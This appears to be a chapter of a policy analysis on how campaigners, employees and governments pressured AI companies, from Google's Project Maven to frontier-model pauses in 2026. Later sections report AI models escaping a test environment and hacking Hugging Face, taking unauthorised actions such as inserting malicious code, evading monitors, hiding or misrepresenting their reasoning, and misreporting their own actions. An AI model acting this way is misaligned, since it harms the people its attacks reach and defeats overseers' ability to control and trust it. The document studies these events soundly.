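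In July 2020, during an investigation by Canadian privacy regulators, Clearview AI stopped offering face recognition in Canada but continued to sell it to police in the United States. A vendor loses relatively little by leaving one market if it can keep selling in others.

Customers can also get around their own rules. New York's police were not supposed to use Clearview after 2020, but in June 2024 a fire marshal ran a search on their behalf to identify a student protester. Critics who persuade one organisation to stop using a tool may also need to check whether other organisations are using it on that organisation's behalf.

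### Google and military work

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

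Google's staff got the company to leave Project Maven and to pledge limits on its future contracts. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. The pledge also left room for other military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law.

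The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Google gave up little business by making it in 2018, when the company did little military work. By 2025 governments were spending far more on military AI, and rivals were competing for the work. The employees who had forced the pledge could not enforce it, since Google had written the principles and could rewrite them. Pi and colleagues record the Maven dispute as ending within a year with a withdrawal and a reform, which was true in 2018 but leaves out what happened later.

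Project Nimbus is a useful comparison because the same company faced the same kind of protest. In May 2021 Israel's government signed the $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The contract bars the companies from withdrawing services, even during a boycott, and from refusing to serve particular government bodies. Hundreds of workers signed letters and organised protests, and in April 2024 Google fired dozens of people after sit-ins at its offices. Both companies kept the contract and said it was not for military workloads.

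Google could leave Maven in 2018 by letting a contract expire, but to leave Nimbus it would have to break one, and perhaps pay damages and lose the trust of other governments. Google's managers had also seen how much disruption Maven caused and were readier to fire protesters. Both differences help explain the outcome, but campaigners could have influenced only the contract, and only if they had known about it before it was signed. Once a customer can insist on service despite a boycott, later protests have to make staying worse for the company than breaking the agreement.

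### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes. It listed levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safeguards.

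Many outsiders relied on this promise, although no campaign had won it. What happened to it shows how long a company's own limits can last when it faces competition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The policy likewise argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

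Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Test results were ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help anyone make a weapon. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

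The old policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic developed filters to block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons because the policy required them, and it switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025. The company says these measures were manageable. It rewrote the policy, ending its commitment to pause, before it reached higher levels that might not have been manageable and before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went ahead.

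Two conditions for delay remain in Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Neither condition applies in a close race where at least one rival lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

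People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, specifically if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was to blame for giving the impression that the policy was binding. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong said that employees had described it as binding more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

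The written policy supports the employee, but the critics have the better argument about the promise's purpose. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that rivals might not stop. A commitment to pause was valuable only if it would hold in that situation, so a clause that let Anthropic drop it then removed most of its value. Few outsiders would have relied on the commitment if staff had told them Anthropic could drop it if rivals didn't stop.

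The new version has more checks on Anthropic. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports and may publish their criticisms. Another outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, though not whether the results were safe. The board must approve changes to the policy. By 8 July, less than five months later, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

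Anthropic also replaced some firm rules with public goals that it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, which was to build a system at least as good at breaking Anthropic's safeguards as all the outside researchers the company pays to try. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal and the result are public, but Anthropic chose the target and ran the comparison itself.

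On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. So a company can hold back a model without having promised to, at least when investors don't punish it.

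This pause is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023 because it covers release but not training. Anthropic's chief executive now wants to slow AI development, but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He says the company hopes to formalise its latest voluntary steps over time. Until it does, they will be even easier to reverse than the policy was.

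### Promises nobody checks

A company can also break a promise without withdrawing it. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. The government created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

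Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple was last with 13. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them. None had done enough to help citizens understand the technology. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average for that category was about 17 percent.

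The researchers counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But customers, campaigners and reporters can't tell a secretive company from one that has done nothing, so they have little evidence to use against either.

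Some high scores are just as uninformative. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them had no models that made either and passed automatically. Other companies scored well for things they might have done without promising to. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the commitments had changed the companies' conduct.

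They recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company will do and what would count as proof, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. The same advice applies to concessions that campaigners negotiate. For instance, outsiders could have checked Amazon's moratorium more easily if the company had agreed to publish a list of the police forces using Rekognition.

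### What made some wins last

The wins that lasted longest were practically impossible to undo. Once British students had their teachers' grades and a university place, the government could hardly take them back, and Stanford could not reverse vaccinations it had already given. The need for each algorithm also passed within months, so its owner had little reason to bring it back.

In 2025, Anthropic settled with authors who had sued it for using pirated books. It agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, destroy its copies of the pirated files and certify that it had done so. It can't easily reverse either step. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors did not win a general right to refuse the use of their books for training.

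Outside enforcement helped when an owner could go back on a commitment. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its tool, then delayed for years. The court could punish the delay, which a campaign group could not have done. This suggests a trade-off in which owners who act voluntarily tend to act sooner but can change their minds more freely. There are too few well-documented cases to say how strong the trade-off is.

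Bans and court rulings do not make a win permanent either. San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, after a campaign by 26 organisations. A lawsuit later accused the police of getting others to run searches for them, and in March 2024 voters let the police try out new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. In Germany, the constitutional court struck down the legal basis for a police data system in the state of Hesse in 2023. The state amended its law that year, and civil rights lawyers soon went back to court to challenge it.

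Cost explains much of the remaining difference in how long wins lasted. Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face recognition has lasted six years, and that work was only ever a small part of its business. Google kept its weapons pledge while military work was unimportant to it, and Anthropic kept its commitment to pause while the required safeguards were affordable. Both companies dropped their promises when competition made them more expensive to keep, or threatened to. If a campaign wins a concession that costs a company little in a young market, the company will probably reconsider it when the market grows.

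Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage and to plan for it before they win. In negotiations, campaigners could ask a company to delete data, let a contract expire or publish regular evidence of compliance, which are all harder to reverse quietly than a statement of principle. They could also seek the same limit from the company's competitors, as Anthropic now does. This would take more work at the start, but it would address the reason both Google and Anthropic gave for changing their minds.

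## Pressure over harm that has not yet happened

The critics who got Character.AI, xAI and the British government to act could point to people whom a system had already hurt. Critics of the most powerful AI models usually can't, and mainly warn of *anticipatory harm*, which is harm they expect but that has not yet happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Pi and colleagues found that critics in several stalled disputes relied on complaints of this kind. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models because of what those models might do, which raises the question of how much outsiders influenced those decisions.

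### Why expected harm is hard to campaign on

A campaign about future harm has no victims to speak for it. Megan Garcia could tell a Senate hearing about her son, and her lawsuit put his conversations with a chatbot in front of reporters and a judge. Someone who fears a catastrophe in 2028 can offer only an argument. Such a campaign also poses little threat of damages, because US courts generally won't hear a case unless the plaintiff has been injured or is about to be.

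The evidence is also easier to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru could count how often a system misclassified a face, but critics who warn of future harm have to rely on forecasts and on tests of what a model can do, and the developer runs most of those tests. The developer can point out that respectable experts disagree and wait, without having to refute the forecasts.

The size of the demand also matters. Amazon could drop police customers with little effect on its business, but a company that sells access to advanced models can't stop building them without giving up its main business. Suppose a developer loses 500 million dollars for each month of delay, 400 million of it to rivals who carry on. A six-month pause would cost it 3 billion dollars if it stopped alone and 600 million if everyone stopped. By comparison, QuitGPT cost OpenAI 168 million dollars a year on the most generous assumptions.

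A campaign can succeed before anyone has been harmed. Apple's critics feared that governments would use its photo scan to look for political material, though none had yet done so, and Beaumont attacked Recall before Microsoft had released it. Both companies gave way within a month. In each case the critics could describe exactly how the harm would happen, and the feature was not the company's main business. A demand that threatens most of a company's income may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a lack of victims. But two cases are too few to settle this, and both features were much easier to understand than a claim about machines escaping human control.

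### Four campaigns against frontier AI

*Frontier* models are the most capable ones at any given time. Campaigners have pressed the companies that build them in several ways since 2023:

| Campaign | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Every AI laboratory should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No laboratory announced a pause |
| Letter from 60 UK lawmakers, August 2025 | Google DeepMind should keep its promises on safety reporting | The company said it was keeping them |
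| Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London, September 2025 | Anthropic should stop its race to build more powerful AI; DeepMind should promise to stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did | Neither company agreed |
| March in San Francisco, March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI should each promise to pause if the others did | None made the promise |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter, and more than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk, who founded xAI the same year. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He presented this as the company's existing schedule rather than a concession, and he didn't promise to wait.

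Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the letter was premature. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker answer to the letter's signatories, who also wanted the time for shared safety rules and outside oversight. In September 2026 Amodei was himself proposing common standards and outside evaluators, which didn't depend on having more capable models first.

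The lawmakers' complaint was much narrower. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had signed voluntary commitments on testing and transparency. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document until weeks later. In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, the lawmakers demanded that Google keep the promise it had already made. PIRG and the Guardian later used suppliers' terms of service in a similar way. Meeting the lawmakers' demand would have required little of Google.

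Google admitted no fault, but it published safety documents when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The lawmakers may have helped. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may have helped too, since it also requires safety reporting and Google had agreed to sign it that summer.

The hunger strikers took on far more personal risk and got less. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office for about a month. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside DeepMind's office in London, later organised the San Francisco march. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in reply to an interviewer's question in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it did not commit DeepMind to anything.

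Over three years, some campaigners moved from demanding that companies stop to demanding a conditional promise. This makes sense because, in the example above, each company loses only a fifth as much from a pause that binds every company as from stopping alone. A company that expects its rivals to refuse gives up almost nothing by making the promise, so the promise is easier to win but less valuable.

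Then, in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary, a weaker demand than the commitment to stop that the marchers had wanted. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan attributes the letter to the break-ins, not to the march.

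### The radical flank effect

A campaign that wins nothing for itself can still help another campaign. Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for how a more extreme group affects moderate groups working on the same issue. The moderates may win more concessions from a firm than they could alone, and may look more reasonable by comparison.

In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) model this pressure with two firms and two activists. A confrontational activist threatens both firms with a harmful campaign. A cooperative activist can work with only one firm, and its endorsement shields that firm from attack. The confrontational activist then targets the other firm, which has to make changes that cost it as much as the threatened harm. So the firms compete for the endorsement by offering the cooperative activist bigger changes.

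Suppose the confrontational activist threatens harm that would cost a firm 10 million dollars. Either firm would rather offer the cooperative activist changes costing 9 million than lose 10 million to the attack. So would its rival, and the two outbid each other until their offers approach 10 million. If the threat doubles, the offers climb towards 20 million, even though the cooperative activist has done nothing different. A donor who cares only about the total change might fund the confrontational group, because a stronger threat raises both what the attacked firm gives up and what the protected firm offers.

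The three researchers had people play this game online. The firms in the game were two advertising companies that could identify internet users by their devices. One already had a basic privacy policy and the other had none. A group called PrivacyPlus offered an endorsement, and a group called Stryker threatened to hack them.

As the model predicts, firms offered PrivacyPlus more when Stryker could do more harm, and players acting as donors moved money from PrivacyPlus to Stryker. The donors moved more when their goal was the two groups' combined achievement. Both activists also favoured the firm that already had a privacy policy. Stryker threatened that firm with a milder campaign, and the firm offered PrivacyPlus less than its rival did. The players' opinions of one another had little effect on how the firms competed.

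Baron and colleagues say they ran the experiment to measure these tendencies, not to test the theory. The rules also guaranteed that the threat would work, which no real activist can count on. Their example from outside the laboratory is Staples, an office supplies chain. Staples worked with Greenpeace to monitor a paper supplier's promise to protect forests while the Rainforest Action Network protested at Staples shops.

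Each role has a rough counterpart in AI. Stop AI, which Reichstadter co-founded, blocked the doors of Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, works with Anthropic and has people inside the company.

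There is only a weak case that Stop AI made Anthropic more willing to work with METR. METR can't shield Anthropic from protesters, who turned up anyway. The threat was also small, since AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) puts the crowd at around a hundred and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. In the model, a weak threat produces small offers. The experiment also suggests that activists go easier on a firm that already limits itself, but these protesters chose the company best known for talking about safety. They probably cared less about Anthropic's policies than about its being in the news that day and ahead of its rivals.

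The opposite effect is also possible if executives or voters come to associate every critic with the most extreme one. Moderates in AI have reason to worry about this because they depend on companies for access to models, and a company can withdraw that access.

### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops got large companies to change their plans and products without proving that the crops had harmed anyone. In 1999 the big British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and Unilever and Nestlé did the same with products they sold in Britain. That October the American seed company Monsanto promised not to sell a technology that made crops produce sterile seeds, which would have prevented farmers from saving seed to replant. The technology was still years from the market, so Monsanto gave way over a harm that had not yet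 happened. The European Union approved no new GM crops for about five years from the late 1990s.

Several conditions helped the campaign against GM food in Europe. Campaign groups had been organising since the 1980s, so they were ready when the first shipments of GM soya arrived in late 1996. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. This had nothing to do with GM crops, but it left shoppers with little faith in official assurances about food. Green parties soon joined the governments of France and Germany. Supermarkets could also buy ordinary soya for a little more money, and their customers gained nothing obvious from GM soya.

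AI shares some of these conditions. Experts disagree about the danger, the companies expect large profits, and people distrust both the companies and the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Political allies were scarce in 2023 but easier to find by late 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI in that November's midterm elections. In September, the House Democratic leader had said that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

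The important difference between GM food and AI is what customers want. A supermarket that dropped GM soya kept its shoppers, but a software company that gave up the best coding model would fall behind its competitors. It has no substitute comparable to ordinary soya, except perhaps an older model. AI developers also sell directly to many of their users, so campaigners can't always find an intermediary that would lose little by dropping the product.

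Even the GM campaign had limited reach. Europe grows GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, while the United States grows them on more than 70 million. Stopping a crop in one region still keeps it out of that region's fields, but an AI model withheld in Europe could cause harm there while running somewhere else. A regional success would therefore be worth less to people who fear a worldwide catastrophe.

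Protest also affected companies that sold nothing in supermarkets. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studies how Germany's movement against genetic engineering influenced drug companies in the 1980s. Public opposition made investment in the technology look uncertain and weakened the managers who supported it. The effect of the opposition therefore depended partly on each company's internal politics, including how firmly its leaders were committed to the technology.

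Hoechst, one of the largest of these companies, applied in 1984 to make human insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt. Opponents challenged the plant in court, and production didn't start until 1998. Meanwhile, diabetics could buy insulin made the same way by the American company Eli Lilly. This is an awkward precedent for supporters of an AI pause. A foreign rival took the business, and a campaign that succeeded without proof of harm delayed a product that turned out to be safe and useful.

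The internal route looks more promising for AI than the supermarket route. More than a thousand employees had signed a letter about slowing down, and some had resigned. Their companies' chief executives were saying the technology might be dangerous. If Weber and colleagues are right, outside critics could have had an effect by strengthening these people's position, but the public would see very little of it.

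### Mythos and the June halt

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because its own tests had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, examples of which it published. No campaign had asked for this restriction. When Anthropic released a version to the public in June with extra safeguards, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

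Sceptics had another explanation, that warnings about a model's power are good advertising. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to say the same of Amodei's proposals for regulation that June. The publicity was surely welcome, but the flaws were real, and a company looking only for customers would have sold the model to more than 150. Later the White House also helped keep access narrow by stopping Anthropic from adding more companies.

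The June halt was entirely the government's doing. On 10 June, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Two days later, the government issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Users could find the weaknesses in a piece of code by asking the model to fix it. Officials phoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model, and they complained that he wasn't taking the matter seriously. According to Mowshowitz, two models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could easily find the same weaknesses.

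If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers. It does show how much depends on who complains. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and also supplied it with computing power, and its report led to the worldwide withdrawal of frontier models within days, after campaigners had spent three years asking for less. This was still public politics, because the report mattered only insofar as officials could act on it. Nobody has shown that Amazon wanted or expected a shutdown.

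### OpenAI's two delays

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan, OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions during a test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran.

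In August, OpenAI announced that its tests could not rule out that Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks. That is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023. The rules required stronger safeguards before OpenAI went further with the model. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and voluntarily told the White House.

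On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had added stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and it reported that Astra followed security limits better than its predecessor. It also found that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

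The rule delayed the release and made it safer, but it didn't keep the capability off the market. Someone who wanted no critical-level model on sale would have considered this a defeat.

OpenAI's own tests are the best explanation for the delay, because they triggered a rule that existed before the result. The July break-in probably explains why the company took the rule so seriously, and why Anthropic had also paused training. The two competitors paused at about the same time, which also makes a campaign against either one a less likely cause.

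Pressure from staff is harder to rule out as a cause of the training pauses. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for the pauses. One was a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story". But the break-ins had also prompted the letter, so they could have led to the pauses without it.

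Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what a company is doing. That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It did not reveal until the start of September that it had stopped some training for several weeks, a period that may well have overlapped with the August statement.

The same report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to sell. Model 2 was therefore already deployed inside the company, and a campaign against its public release would have opposed something Anthropic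 did not plan to do.

In late September OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company in its headline as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had faults in staying within what a user had authorised and in accurately reporting what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone debated it.

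Internal tests again appear to be the immediate cause of the delay. But delaying was also easy for OpenAI, since customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and the decision came two weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman had welcomed that proposal. Releasing a model with known safety faults so soon afterwards would have been embarrassing. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also places the delay within a wider push to slow down. No one outside OpenAI knows how far the model fell short of the required standard, or whether the company would have released a model with the same test results a year earlier. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

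### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei described three separate delays:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had put back pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

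Anthropic said it paused the release because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop). This is good evidence that internal tests caused the pause, though only Anthropic has seen the results.

Amodei was vaguer about the training delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he denied any particular security incident and said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. These reasons would apply at almost any time, so they don't explain why Anthropic delayed training in November.

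Amodei's September essay partly explains why he changed his mind. He cited two developments: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Ortutay notes that METR had since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. None of this came from a campaign, although an executive has little reason to credit people protesting outside the building.

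Outside pressure had grown. Days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters on 19 November wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company.

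Eleven days after the protest, Amodei promised that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. Nolan presents this as an attempt to address the critics' concerns. The promise concerns the same subject as the protest, but a two-week wait is much weaker than a ban.

The dates don't show whether outside pressure led to the decision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused releases, without saying when, so the decision may have come before the coalition's statement and the protest. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so managers were probably discussing the delay when the criticism peaked, but they could have been discussing it since September. The announcement only loosely meets the timing check, one of the five for crediting outsiders, and it can't show that the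 demand came before the decision.

Employees may have had more influence than the crowd. In the November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If recruits can influence OpenAI or Google this way, Anthropic's own researchers can presumably influence Anthropic by leaving. Anthropic was also transferring more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, which is easier if they want to switch.

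The government had ordered nothing, but calls in Washington for new restrictions were growing. Anthropic could have been acting first to avoid them, as a firm does in Egorov and Harstad's model. That doesn't fit very well with Amodei's request for a federal law that required testing and let states go further. But such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Karpf, a critic of technology companies, had objected in September that Anthropic was a poor choice to set the pace for everyone because it was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

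Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, with no sign that investors objected to the decision. The price may have risen for other reasons, including a rumour that the company had made a breakthrough in codebreaking. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that tests caused the release pause, and that the summer's incidents and faster progress made Anthropic more willing to delay training. Critics and unhappy staff may have affected when it acted and how much it said in public. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and is sometimes forced into it "in ways that are not obvious".

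METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Amodei has said the company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic lets the evaluators observe that decision and publish what they see, outsiders could learn for the first time when the company decided and which test results it had at the time.

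## Whether civil society can check the deployment of dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's own tests explain at least part of its caution in November 2026. It would be harder to restrain a company that wanted to go ahead. *Civil society* means campaign groups, users, researchers, journalists and others who belong to neither the government nor the company. The argument that they could stop such a company from deploying a dangerous model has six premises:

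1. Outsiders learn of the danger in time to act.
2. Someone with leverage over the company acts.
3. The company can afford what they ask for.
4. Rivals don't cancel out its restraint.
5. Stopping the release stops the danger.
6. Outside pressure favours caution.

A campaign prevents the harm only if all six conditions hold. If each held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 26 percent of the time. But the conditions are linked. An alarming incident, for example, informs outsiders, worries people with leverage and makes rivals more careful. So the true figure could be well above 26 percent, but nobody has measured it.

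### Learning of the danger in time

Developers usually know what a model can do weeks or months before anyone else, and the law only partly closes this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their rules for preventing catastrophes and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of the risks they found. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and they must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

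Campaigners learn less from these disclosures than state officials do. A developer can publish the public summary on the day it releases a model, which leaves campaigners no time to oppose the release. The reports on internal models are exempt from California's public records law. A developer that learned to train more efficiently could also build a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

Outside testers can supply more specific evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the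 developer lets it.

Tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios. If a developer can't measure how much more capable its new model is, outsiders won't learn much from a law that makes it publish the measurements.

Staff can reveal information that laws and tests do not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. They described models that were hard to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could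 fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

Two dozen people are a small, self-selected group, and the report doesn't give a number for "many" employees. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The first premise is therefore partly true. Outsiders now hear early that something is wrong, but they rarely learn which model is involved or when the company plans to release it. The Guardian could tell Microsoft which customer to investigate and for what. A campaigner who had read only Mills's report could ask Anthropic to be careful, but would struggle to ask for anything more specific.

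### Who would act, and what they could ask for

Many of the people with leverage over an AI company also benefit from its models. Customers use them, cloud suppliers earn money from running them, and investors expect to profit. But the people a dangerous capability could hurt often have no relationship with the company. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, patients who weren't customers of the company couldn't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription.

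Pressure from employees is the best reply to this objection, since employees know more than outsiders and are hard to replace. But in September 2026 a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that although "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

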